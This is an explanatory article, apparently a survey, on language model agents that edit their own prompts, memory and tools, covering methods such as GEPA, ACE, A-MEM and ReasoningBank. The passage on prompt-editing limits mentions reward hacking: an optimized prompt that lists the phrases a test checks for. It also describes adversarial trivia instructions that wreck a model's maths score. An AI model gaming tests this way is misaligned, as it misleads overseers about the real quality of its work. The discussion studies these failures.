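# Self-improving language model agents: editing tools, memory and knowledge, together or one at a time

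## What a self-improving agent edits and the loop it runs

A self-improving language model agent is an AI system that reviews how its earlier tasks went and then edits its own written instructions, tools, stored procedures or notes on past work. The language model itself usually stays as its developer released it. Engineers have mostly built and repaired these parts by hand, which takes time, and their repairs become outdated when the tasks change. Since about 2023, researchers have handed more of the repair work to language models. Some methods let the model edit only one kind of part, such as the instructions or the memory, while others let it edit several kinds and choose which to change. A model that can edit more kinds of parts can address more causes of failure, but it also has more ways to break something that worked.

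### Model, harness and artifact

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools in steps to finish a task. It might open a file, run a command, read the result and choose the next command. The *harness* is everything around the model that shapes this work. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) compares the model to an engine and the harness to the rest of the vehicle. A system without a loop answers once and stops, and without controls nobody can tell whether the system did the work it reports.

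The word "harness" is recent in this sense. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) credit the spread of the formula "agent = model + harness" to a series that Trivedy wrote for the software company LangChain in early 2026. Many papers use "scaffold" for roughly the same thing. An evaluation harness is different; it is a program that runs a whole agent against test tasks. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and describe seven subsystems: the loop that alternates model calls with actions, the connection to the model, the tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, the coordination of sub-agents, and extension points such as plug-ins. The smallest of the eleven, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, a command line. Its reported scores on bug-fixing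 tasks are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the figures come from different models and dates. A bigger harness is not necessarily better, which matters when a program can keep adding to it.

An *artifact* is one editable, lasting part of the harness, such as a prompt (a standing instruction), a tool, a memory entry or a skill. A *skill* is a stored procedure, in text or code, that the agent can load when a task calls for it. Much of a harness usually can't be edited. For example, *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows edits to prompts, skills and memories on one set of tasks and only to skills on two others, and leaves tool interfaces and execution policies unchanged on all of them.

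The kinds of artifact partly overlap. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, that a skill can be stored in a tool, an instruction, a memory entry or control code. Two methods described as "learning skills" may therefore edit quite different things.

### Why fixed weights leave room to improve

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. With the weights fixed, the same input always yields the same probabilities for the possible outputs. But the harness supplies most of the input, sets which actions the model can take, and turns the model's output into real commands. Changing how the harness does any of this changes what the agent does.

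Ren and colleagues separate this lasting configuration from the temporary state of a single task, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished plan. An agent that corrects a mistake halfway through a task changes only the temporary state, so the next task starts without the correction unless something writes it into the harness.

Adding one artifact, such as a skill, can greatly improve an agent's score on a task. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 left out a necessary filter in a data-processing task and scored 0.67. Lin and colleagues gave the same model a skill that a language model had written from earlier attempts, and it scored 1.0. This is a single task chosen as an illustration, so we can't infer the average gain from it.

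Their notation is compact. At step t the agent is

Aₜ = (f, Hₜ)

where f is the model and Hₜ is the harness. The model has no index because it does not change. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, and each task x leaves behind a *trajectory* τ, the full record of messages, tool calls, outputs and errors, along with a final output y. The evidence Dₜ is the set of all these triples (x, τ, y). A second model or agent, the *evolver* e, reads the evidence and the old harness and produces an edit, and applying the edit gives the next harness:

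ΔHₜ = e(Hₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

Hₜ = Apply(Hₜ₋₁, ΔHₜ)

The agent that does the tasks is the *solver*. One model can fill both roles, under different instructions.

### One round of the loop

*Position* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the paper that presents the A-Evolve system, describes a thought experiment in which an agent reads a cloud platform's raw server logs and computes routine figures. These include the 95th-percentile latency of each endpoint, meaning the time within which an address on the server answers 95 of every 100 requests. An update to the logging software then renames a field or moves it inside a nested structure, and the next day the agent starts to fail. This kind of fault is ordinary. The model is as capable as it was before the update, but the agent will fail in the same way every day until there is a lasting change.

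A full round of the loop would go like this:

1. Solve. The solver attempts its tasks with the current harness. In A-Evolve it can read the artifacts during this phase but cannot write to them, so that runs stay reproducible.
2. Record. The system saves every trajectory. In the log example, the record fills up with calls that look for a field under its old name.
3. Diagnose. The evolver reads the record and looks for a cause. Twenty failed latency reports may have a single one, a parser that assumes yesterday's format.
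4. Edit. The evolver adds an artifact, patches or reorganises an existing one, or removes one that has become obsolete. Here it writes an adapter function for the new format, corrects the stored description of the log fields and adds tests for both.
5. Check. A *gate* examines the proposed edit, by running tests or by asking a person to review it.
6. Keep or discard. If the edit passes, the solver works with the new harness from then on. If it fails, the old harness stays.

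The gate returns a number cₜ that is either 1 or 0. If cₜ = 1, the new harness is Apply(Hₜ₋₁, ΔHₜ), and if cₜ = 0, it is still Hₜ₋₁. The gate must account for both *repairs*, which are tasks that the edit turns from failed to passed, and *regressions*, which are tasks that it turns from passed to failed. For example, replacing the old field name with the new one everywhere would repair today's report but might break any report that covers last month's logs. Some loops have no gate. The two equations above, as Lin, Wu and colleagues write them, apply every edit that the evolver produces.

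An operator could also respond to the broken log reader more bluntly, by retraining the model on recent logs or appending the failed run to the agent's memory. In the A-Evolve paper, Lin and colleagues object that retraining is expensive and risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities as training adds new ones, all to fix a mismatch in one file format. Appending the run takes little effort, but the solver then has to find the right entry and work out the parsing again each time. Their argument is stronger for the nested structure than for the plain rename. If only a name has changed, a one-line note with the new name might work as well as a new function and would be easier to check.

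### What, when and by what kind of rule

Self-improvement loops differ in what the evolver may edit, when it edits, and whether it follows a fixed rule or reasons about the failure. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) organises the field by "what", "when" and "how", and the A-Evolve paper groups earlier work in nearly the same way.

In a *single-artifact method*, the evolver may edit only one kind of artifact, while a *unified evolver* may edit several kinds and chooses among them. For the log reader, a method that edits only prompts could add an instruction that gives the new field name. A method that edits only tools could rewrite the parser, but it could not change any instruction that still mentions the old name. A unified evolver could change both, but because it has to choose, it could also edit the wrong one.

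Gao and colleagues distinguish change within a task from change between tasks. Changes between tasks can follow different schedules. An evolver that acts after every failure responds quickly, but it may write a permanent fix for a network error that would have gone away by itself. One that waits for a batch of trajectories can tell a recurring fault from noise, but faults such as broken latency reports stay unfixed while it waits.

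A fixed rule might store every trajectory and retrieve the most similar one when a new task arrives. Other fixed rules mutate and recombine prompts and keep the variants that score best. An evolver that is itself an agent can also rerun the failing command, compare several trajectories, diagnose the cause, and conclude that no edit is necessary. However, it uses more computation on each edit, and its diagnosis can be wrong.

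These choices are independent, though comparisons often mix them. In the A-Evolve paper's overview table, fixed rules edit only stored knowledge, while reasoning evolvers edit knowledge, tools and tests. The paper's text also describes systems in between, where a language model reasons about each edit but may change only the prompt text. When a unified, reasoning evolver beats a fixed-rule memory, the gain may come from the wider range of edits, the reasoning, or both, and only a comparison that changes one at a time can separate them.

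### Where the boundary runs

Ren and colleagues divide self-improvement into methods that change only the model's weights and methods that change only the harness. Weight updates take longer and cost more, but they can spread a gain across many tasks. Harness edits are faster and easier to reverse, but they depend more on context. Lin and colleagues, in the A-Evolve paper, add that people can audit code and tests in a way that they cannot audit weights. This is an advantage only if a person or program does the audit.

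A few cases are borderline. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) and changes weights, harness and task solutions together. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts the choice of underlying model as part of the harness. An evolver that can change the model could raise the score by switching to a stronger one, without learning anything from the failures. This would change f in the notation above, and a fair test of harness editing holds f constant.

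*Test-time scaling* also falls outside the boundary. It means using more computation on each task, for example by making several attempts, without changing the harness. A solver with enough time might work out the new log format from scratch every morning but be no better prepared the next day. Gao and colleagues require that a self-evolving agent's changes come from its own experience, persist, and arise at least partly on its own initiative. They treat full autonomy as an aspiration and include systems that fall short of it.

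A system can also rewrite its own evolver. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) grades systems on five levels, from fully manual improvement to general recursive self-improvement. A system that proposes, tests and applies its own edits but keeps a fixed evolver is at level three. To reach level four, it must also rewrite its own improvement procedure, within a limited domain. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds that systems retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. It does not find that existing studies establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

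### From proofs to trials

The idea of a self-improving program predates language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that does the rewriting, once it has proved that the rewrite will bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone. This requirement prevents bad edits if the program's starting assumptions are true, but it also rules out every useful change that the program cannot prove useful with the time and memory it has. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Ren and colleagues recount that other early systems had to search enormous spaces of low-level code or raw weights. Language models made that search easier because they can propose changes in plain language and ordinary code. Two systems appeared in 2023: Reflexion, which writes a comment on a failed attempt for use in the next one,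 and Voyager, which plays Minecraft and saves working programs as skills. In October of that year, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a program that asks a language model for several improved versions of some code and returns the best, then ran the program on itself. With GPT-4 as the model, the result outperformed the original program on a small set of tasks. They called this "not full recursive self-improvement" because the model itself did not change. STOP judges a change by its measured results instead of requiring a proof. Trials are much easier to run than proofs are to find, but a bad edit can pass them by luck.

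### Three recurring benchmarks

Experiments on these systems rely heavily on three collections of test tasks. A common score is *pass@1*, the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt. The most informative scores come from *held-out tasks*, which researchers hide from the evolver and reserve for the final measurement.

AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify, with about 100 fictitious users. The agent writes code that operates the apps through 457 APIs (calls that the apps accept from other programs). Automatic tests then check whether the agent reached the goal. *ProST* (2025) reports that AppWorld's 750 tasks are split into 105 for training, 60 for validation, 168 for a normal test and 417 for a harder test with apps that do not appear in training.

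Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 hand-made command-line tasks, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Each comes with an instruction, an isolated software environment, a test suite and a reference solution, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes. This is a small pool for a method that must learn from some tasks and be tested on others. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) splits it into 36 development tasks and 53 held-out tasks, so each held-out task accounts for almost two percentage points of the score.

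SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the code, and hidden tests check that its change solves the problem and breaks nothing else. OpenAI, which had curated the set, advised against using it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). Reviewers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details from memory. This memorization is less damaging for research on harness editing, because the same model is tested before and after the edits and its memory raises both scores. It can still distort the comparison if an edit makes the model better at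 recalling a fix it has already seen.

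## Rewriting only the instructions

Some methods edit only the prompt, which is the easiest part of an agent to change. Every agent has one, it is plain text, and editing it requires no access to the model's weights or the code around the model.

Early methods relied more on search than on diagnosis. APE (2022) had a language model propose many instructions for a task and kept the one that scored best. Promptbreeder (2023) evolved prompts over generations, along with the instructions for mutating them. TextGrad (2024) added written criticism. A model comments on an output, and the system uses the comments to revise the prompts that produced it. Later methods make more use of the agent's trajectory.

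### GEPA: reflect, rewrite and test

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, describe an optimizer whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto. It can improve a system with several prompts, such as one that writes search queries and another that answers from the results. GEPA learns from one set of tasks and scores its candidates on a second, the validation set. Its pool of candidates at first holds only the original system. Each round then goes as follows:

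1. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and, in rotation, one of its prompts.
2. It runs the candidate on a few learning tasks (three in the experiments). It saves the trajectories, the scores and any text that the scoring program produced, such as compiler errors.
3. A language model reads the current prompt with these records and writes a new version. Its instructions ask it to include niche facts about the task, which the solver may otherwise lack next time.
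4. GEPA runs the new version on the same few tasks and discards it unless the average score rises.
5. If the score rises, the new version joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every validation task.

When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest validation average.

The text that comes with a score can matter a great deal. In HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the feedback lists the relevant articles the system has not yet found. A score of zero alone would show only that the answer was wrong. The original prompt for the second search was one line asking for a query. GEPA's version explains that the first search often covers only one entity and that the second should look for a connected one. For example, if the first article gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the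 query should name the region.

### Why a prompt that wins one task survives

The choice in step 1 determines which prompts have descendants. Suppose that the pool holds three candidates and the validation set has five tasks:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| B | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| C | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |

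For each task, GEPA lists the candidates with the best score. A and B tie on the first three tasks, A alone leads on task 4, and C alone leads on task 5. One candidate *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one, and GEPA removes every dominated candidate. A dominates B, so GEPA removes B even though it passes three tasks. It keeps C, which passes only one, because no candidate dominates it. The remaining candidates form the *Pareto front*. GEPA draws the next parent from this front, with each candidate's probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it leads, which gives A 4/5 and C 1/5.

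C's prompt presumably contains something useful that A's lacks. An optimizer that always edited A would have to rediscover it, whereas one that edits C can keep it and improve performance on the other four tasks. GEPA would not return C itself as the final prompt, because C's average is too low.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The unchanged system averaged 48.84. Always editing the top scorer gave 54.89, keeping the best four candidates gave 53.95, and Pareto selection gave 61.28.

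However, keeping a pool of candidate prompts may not always be worth the extra attempts. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) compares GEPA with ReAPO, an optimizer that repeatedly revises one prompt instead of keeping a pool. After a transfer to another model, the confidence intervals of the two methods overlapped on four of six benchmarks, although GEPA had used 2.5 to 7.8 times as many attempts. But in a separate test, every later ReAPO revision inherited one bad instruction, whereas GEPA could have gone back to a different candidate.

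### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO makes a group of attempts at each task and adjusts the model's weights to favour the attempts that score above the group's average. GRPO had 24,000 attempts on every benchmark. The scores below are for Qwen3 8B.

| Benchmark | Unchanged | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts by GEPA |
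|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-article questions) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (multi-article fact checking) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following exact constraints) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (protecting personal data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
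| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA's lead of about six points over GRPO comes mostly from HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA gets feedback listing the missing articles, while GRPO learns only from a numerical score. The comparison is therefore partly between two kinds of feedback, which makes it weaker evidence that editing prompts beats training weights in general. On AIME, GRPO scored six points higher. The GRPO runs in the table trained only a small set of added weights, but training all the weights on a version of HoVer left a similar gap.

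The saving in attempts is more convincing. GEPA used most of its attempts to score candidates on the validation set, and needed only 79 to 737 learning attempts to reach its best prompts. It also works on models with closed weights. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised the average score from 53.03 to 65.22, and the GEPA runs cost $86 in total.

### ACE: a playbook edited line by line

Most of these benchmarks use short pipelines with a few model calls. An agent that operates apps over many steps needs many small facts, such as which call lists a user's contacts and which results come in pages. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Context Engineering* that prompt optimizers tend to drop such details in favour of short, general advice. Their method, ACE, keeps the details in a long list called a playbook. The playbook could also count as a memory, but the solver reads it as part of its instructions.

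Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice or code, and two counters for how often the solver marked it helpful or harmful. Three roles maintain the list:

- The generator is the solver. It attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it.
- The reflector reads the trajectory and extracts lessons from what worked and what failed. It can refine them over several rounds.
- The curator turns the lessons into a few new or corrected entries.

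Ordinary code then merges these entries into the playbook without using a language model, appending new ones and updating existing ones in place. A separate step removes near-duplicate entries by comparing their meanings. The rest of the playbook stays unchanged.

This caution is a response to a failure that Zhang and colleagues observed in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model rewrites its whole sheet of advice after each task. In one run on AppWorld, the sheet had reached 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the sheet to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without a sheet. Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. A limit on how much the text may shrink in one step would have caught this case, but it would miss a rewrite that dropped only a few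 important lines.

The ACE paper also reports a test without local updates. On AppWorld's normal test, the agent completed 63.7% of tasks with no playbook, 67.3% when the model rewrote the whole playbook and 76.2% with local updates. Most of the gain thus depended on leaving old entries unchanged.

The plain agent averaged 42.4 across AppWorld's two tests and two measures of success, compared with 46.4 with GEPA and 59.4 with ACE. All three used the model DeepSeek-V3.1. ACE still averaged 57.2 without the correct answers, because the reflector could learn from errors produced by running code. ACE's advantage over GEPA depends on how much detail the task needs. ACE scored 90.2 against GEPA's 76.4 on medical diagnosis, but only 52.9 against 52.2 on writing database queries.

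Learning on AppWorld took 39.3 million input tokens with ACE and 204.1 million with GEPA. That measurement used one pass over the tasks and one round of reflection, while the main results allowed up to five of each.

### When the playbook does harm

Local updates preserve old text but don't verify that the new text is correct. On FiNER, a test of labelling financial documents, the model scored 70.7 without a playbook. The score fell to 67.3 when ACE learned during the test without seeing the correct answers.

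The playbook can also keep growing. ACE's design includes pruning, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the released code only appends entries, without effective pruning. That paper therefore capped the playbook at 100 entries. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also let the curator revise, merge and delete entries. Its accuracy on a set of financial calculations was 80.5%, compared with 70.0% for a version of ACE that could only add entries. Its reflector was also given confirmed earlier failures, so deletion may not explain the whole difference.

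Chance also has a large effect. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) describes three ACE runs in each of several settings. The same procedure produced some playbooks that helped and others that lowered the score by more than five points compared with using no playbook. Retesting a playbook changed its score by at most five points, so test noise does not explain these losses. The researchers then cut harmful playbooks to 40% of their length, using the agent's own tags to choose what to keep. In three of four settings, the shorter playbook was still harmful. This is a problem for ACE's counters, which also rely on the agent to judge which entries helped.

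Even a small edit to the playbook can have wide effects if other text depends on it. *SpecForge* (2026) tested ACE, which used its playbook to rewrite a whole set of descriptions of how code behaves. One round broke two descriptions that had been fully correct. The overall score fell from 0.670 to 0.604, and the next two rounds mostly recovered the loss.

### SCOPE: new guidelines during the task

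*SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) changes the prompt while the agent is still working, whereas GEPA finishes its prompt before deployment and ACE normally updates its playbook between tasks. After an error or a completed subtask, a model writes two candidate guidelines and another model call picks the better one. A classifier then labels that guideline *tactical* (for the current task only) or *strategic* (for later tasks too). Only strategic guidelines with a confidence of at least 0.85 persist. SCOPE merges contradictory guidelines, removes those that a more general rule covers, and consolidates a domain's list when it exceeds ten guidelines.

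On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, SCOPE raised the success rate from 14.23% to 38.64%. On GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require several tools, the rate rose from 32.73% to 56.97%. Each system had two attempts at a task and needed only one success, so these figures are not pass@1.

SCOPE's two attempts also used different prompts, one developed for efficiency and the other for thoroughness. The attempts solved 44.85% and 46.06% of the GAIA tasks, and at least one of them solved 56.97%. Nearly 11 of the 24 points gained on GAIA came from adding the second attempt, which is closer to test-time scaling than to improving a prompt. A deployed agent would need a way to tell which of the two answers was right.

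### Training-Free GRPO: comparing attempts in words

It is often unclear from a single trajectory which step mattered. In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025) compare several attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does, but do not update the model's weights. The solver tries each problem five times. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the model summarizes each attempt and writes down why the better ones worked. It then adds, deletes or modifies entries in a list of lessons, or leaves it unchanged. The list goes into the prompt for later problems.

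This raised DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 AIME, averaged over 32 runs per problem. It took three passes over 100 practice problems and cost about $18. Comparing attempts at the same problem helped, since the 2025 score was only 69.3% with one attempt per problem. Lessons that the model wrote without any practice gave 67.3%, slightly worse than no lessons.

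On a web-search test, the score of a weaker model, QwQ-32B, fell from 27.5% to 25.5%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the method needs a capable model. But the test had only 51 tasks, so the drop is a difference of one task, as is the stronger model's gain from 66.7% to 68.6%.

### What text can and cannot change

Prompt editing takes few resources, and an edit adds no code that could crash. An edit can still lead the solver to run a bad command, but a person can read the instruction and see why. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for Terminal-Bench 2.0 grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. It included lessons named after individual tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. One lesson listed the phrases that a task's test checks for in the program's output. A reader can see that it may help the agent pass the test without making it better at the work. *Prompt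 Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) is about this kind of readability. *Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the measure, and it would be much harder to spot in a model's weights.

The solver has to reread the text at every call, however. On AppWorld, an agent with an ACE playbook used about 366,000 input tokens per task, compared with 169,000 for one with GEPA's prompt. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. In a test with GPT-5.1, Zhang and colleagues found that this discount applied to 91.8% of ACE's input and cut the input bill by 82.6% compared with full price. Shorter prompts get the same discount, so the extra length still adds to the bill. In SCOPE, prompt tokens rose by 152%, but output tokens fell by 38.6% because the agent wasted fewer steps.

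The solver also has to follow the text. Pei and colleagues found more than 70 cases in which an agent misused a tool even though the error message listed the valid options. When they put SCOPE's guidelines in the user's message instead of the system prompt, the agent made fewer errors (1,000 against 1,461) but solved fewer tasks (41.21% against 46.06%). Pei and colleagues suspect that it followed the guidelines too strictly and stopped early.

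Harmless-looking additions can do much more damage. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find instructions that lower the score. GEPA inserted trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins around an ordinary formatting rule. With these instructions, GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

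Rewriting the prompt cannot fix some failures. If the control code ends a task at the first timeout, the solver cannot retry, even if the prompt tells it to. A prompt also cannot give the agent access to a database for which it has no tool.

For the agent that can no longer read its server logs, a prompt-only method would write something like: "Latency is now inside the `metrics` object. Older logs keep it at the top level, so check the format before computing the 95th percentile." GEPA might rewrite the whole prompt to include this, and ACE would add it as one entry. SCOPE could write it as soon as the first lookup failed, in time to fix that day's report. Training-Free GRPO would need at least one attempt that found the new field and one that did not.

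The note could also include a few lines of parsing code for the solver to copy. But the solver would still have to apply the code correctly to every report, and each time it could fail to handle the older format. A method that is allowed to edit only the prompt can't install the tested parser that Lin and colleagues prefer in the A-Evolve paper.

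## Reorganising only the memory

A memory can hold far more text than a prompt, because the harness loads only the entries that seem relevant to the current task. Methods that edit only the memory change which entries the agent stores, how it searches those entries, or the program that does both.

### Appending and retrieving

The simplest designs add an entry after each attempt and look up old entries before the next. Reflexion, for example, stores comments on failed attempts. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) classes this memory as purely episodic, meaning that each entry is about a particular past attempt.

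*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), or AWM, stores more general routines, called workflows, that several tasks could share. It is for agents that operate websites. A separate module extracts the workflows from a set of past tasks, each with the user's instruction and the agent's observations and actions. A workflow for changing an order might be to open the order list, search for the order number and press the edit button. AWM adds the workflows to a memory that at first only documents built-in actions such as clicking and typing.

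A store that only grows collects duplicates, outdated facts and lessons from unusual cases. The search typically returns entries from tasks that resemble the new one, but their lessons may not apply to it. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent lessons from different numbers of past tasks and tested it on 187 shopping tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. The agent completed 39.0% of them without memory and 49.7% with lessons from the most similar past task. With lessons from two, three and four past tasks, success fell to 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4%. The extra lessons probably conflicted with the useful ones or distracted the agent from them.

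### A-MEM: notes that revise older notes

One response to a disordered store is to organise it. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, borrow from the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping short paper notes that refer to each other. A-MEM stores each note as

mᵢ = {cᵢ, tᵢ, Kᵢ, Gᵢ, Xᵢ, eᵢ, Lᵢ}

where c is the original text, t the time, K the keywords, G the tags, X a description of the context, e a vector that represents the meaning of the text, and L the links to other notes. Each new piece of conversation goes through three steps:

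1. Write. A language model reads the text and writes the keywords, tags and description. An encoder turns all of these, with the original text, into the vector.
2. Link. The system compares the new vector with every stored one by cosine similarity, eₙ·eⱼ / (|eₙ||eⱼ|), which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. It shows the nearest notes to the model, which decides which ones to link.
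3. Revise. For each of these neighbours, the model decides whether the new note calls for a different description, keywords or tags. The revised note replaces the old one.

Suppose an old note records that a user is looking for a flat in Leeds, and a new one records that she has started work at a hospital there. The model could link the two notes and update the older one's description to include that she was moving for a job. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that the released code links and revises in a single model call, so each new memory needs two calls in total.

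Xu and colleagues tested A-MEM on LoCoMo, a set of questions about conversations that span up to 35 sessions. They measured F1, which here reflects the overlap in words between an answer and the correct one. On questions that combine several sessions, GPT-4o-mini scored 45.85 with A-MEM, 18.41 with the whole conversation, and 25.52 with MemGPT, an earlier memory system that moves text between the prompt and an outside store. A-MEM scored 24.55 on these questions without linking and revision, and 31.24 with linking alone, so revising old notes accounted for most of the gain. A-MEM also used about 2,500 tokens per question, compared with 16,900 for the whole conversation. But on questions that the conversation could not answer, the model scored 69.23 with the whole conversation and 50.03 with A-MEM.

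A-MEM's advantage in accuracy is less clear elsewhere. *MemPro* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on LoCoMo in which a language model judged the answers. With GPT-4o-mini, A-MEM scored 64.16, while putting the whole conversation in the prompt scored 73.83. On LongMemEval, another test of long-term memory, A-MEM scored higher, with 62.20 against 56.89. If a conversation fits in the prompt, a memory may save tokens without improving the answers.

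### ReasoningBank: lessons from success and failure

While A-MEM helps an agent recall what someone said, ReasoningBank stores advice on how to do tasks. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It then extracts strategies that worked if it judged the attempt a success, or ways to avoid the mistake if it judged it a failure. It writes at most three lessons per attempt, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content, and is instructed not to tie them to a particular website. The system adds new lessons without removing old ones.

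Before a new task, the system finds the most similar earlier task and puts its lessons in the solver's prompt. At each step, the solver must discuss whether a lesson is relevant before it acts.

Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with AWM and with Synapse, which stores past trajectories as examples. All three used the same search and appended everything, so the comparison isolates the effect of what the agent writes down. The table shows the percentage of 684 WebArena tasks completed with each.

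| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Synapse (trajectories) | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| AWM (workflows) | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| ReasoningBank (lessons) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

On SWE-bench Verified, ReasoningBank raised the share of solved problems from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Synapse lowered the Pro result from 54.0% to 53.4%.

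Failed attempts were useful only when the memory stored them in a suitable form. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank scored 46.5% when it learned only from successes and 49.7% when it also learned from failures. Adding failed attempts to AWM lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, perhaps because a routine extracted from a failed attempt can lead the solver to repeat the failure.

The judge was right only 72.7% of the time on these tasks. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy and found similar success rates when the judge was right 70% to 90% of the time. This is encouraging for agents whose work nobody grades, although a perfect judge still gave the best result.

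The agent can also make five attempts at a task and compare them before it writes its lessons, much as Training-Free GRPO does. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised the success rate on WebArena from 48.8% to 51.8%. Both figures are pass@1, but producing the lessons takes about five times as many attempts.

### EvolveMem: tuning the search

A-MEM and ReasoningBank change the contents of the memory but keep the designers' settings for how many entries a search returns and how it ranks them. An evolver could also adjust these settings, or even rewrite the memory's code.

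*EvolveMem* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model adjust the settings of a memory system that searches by keyword, by meaning and by labels such as people and places. The model can change how many candidates each search returns, how the system merges the results, how many entries reach the solver and what style of answer the solver should give. It can choose different values for different types of question.

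In each round, the system answers a set of questions and logs its answers, the correct answers, the scores and the entries it used. The model reads this log, looks for causes of failure and proposes new settings. If the score falls by more than a set amount, the system goes back to the best settings so far. If the score hardly changes for two rounds, it alters the settings at random. When the log shows that a fact is missing from the memory, the system rereads the original conversation to find it, so the contents of the memory change as well as the settings.

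On LoCoMo with GPT-4o, seven rounds raised F1 from 30.5 to 54.3, compared with 43.2 for SimpleMem, the best of the fixed memories. The starting point was a deliberately weak keyword search that returned five entries. The first round improved the merging of results and raised the score to 35.8. The second tried to make the results more varied, but the score fell to 34.8 and the system undid the change. In later rounds, the system ignored people's names in some searches and split complicated questions into simpler ones. The last round added a second model call to check doubtful answers and adjusted several settings at once. It brought the largest gain, from 45.4 to 54.3.

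The system chose these settings by their score on the same questions, so 54.3 is not a held-out result. On MemBench, a different memory test, the LoCoMo settings scored 54.3%, two fixed memories scored 57.1%, and settings tuned on MemBench itself scored 67.9%. These differences are uncertain with only 28 samples, but they give little sign that the LoCoMo settings work well on other tests.

It is also unclear how much the loop contributed. When Liu and colleagues replaced the model's diagnosis with random changes, the LoCoMo score fell nearly ten points to 44.67. Yet their table gives 52.27 for a version without self-evolution, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. If the second is right, most of the improvement came from the added search methods and not from tuning them.

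### MemPro: rewriting the memory program

MemPro lets its evolver edit the memory's prompts and code. One part of the memory program condenses conversations or documents into stored entries. Another searches those entries, combines what it finds and decides whether to search again or answer.

MemPro keeps every version of this program in a tree. Each version has a log with its overall score, its score on each type of question, the version it came from and a summary of its main failures. A round has three steps:

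1. Select. The evolver compares the logs and picks a promising version, which need not be the latest.
2. Expand. It edits a copy, runs it on single examples that failed before, and edits again, for up to 20 steps.
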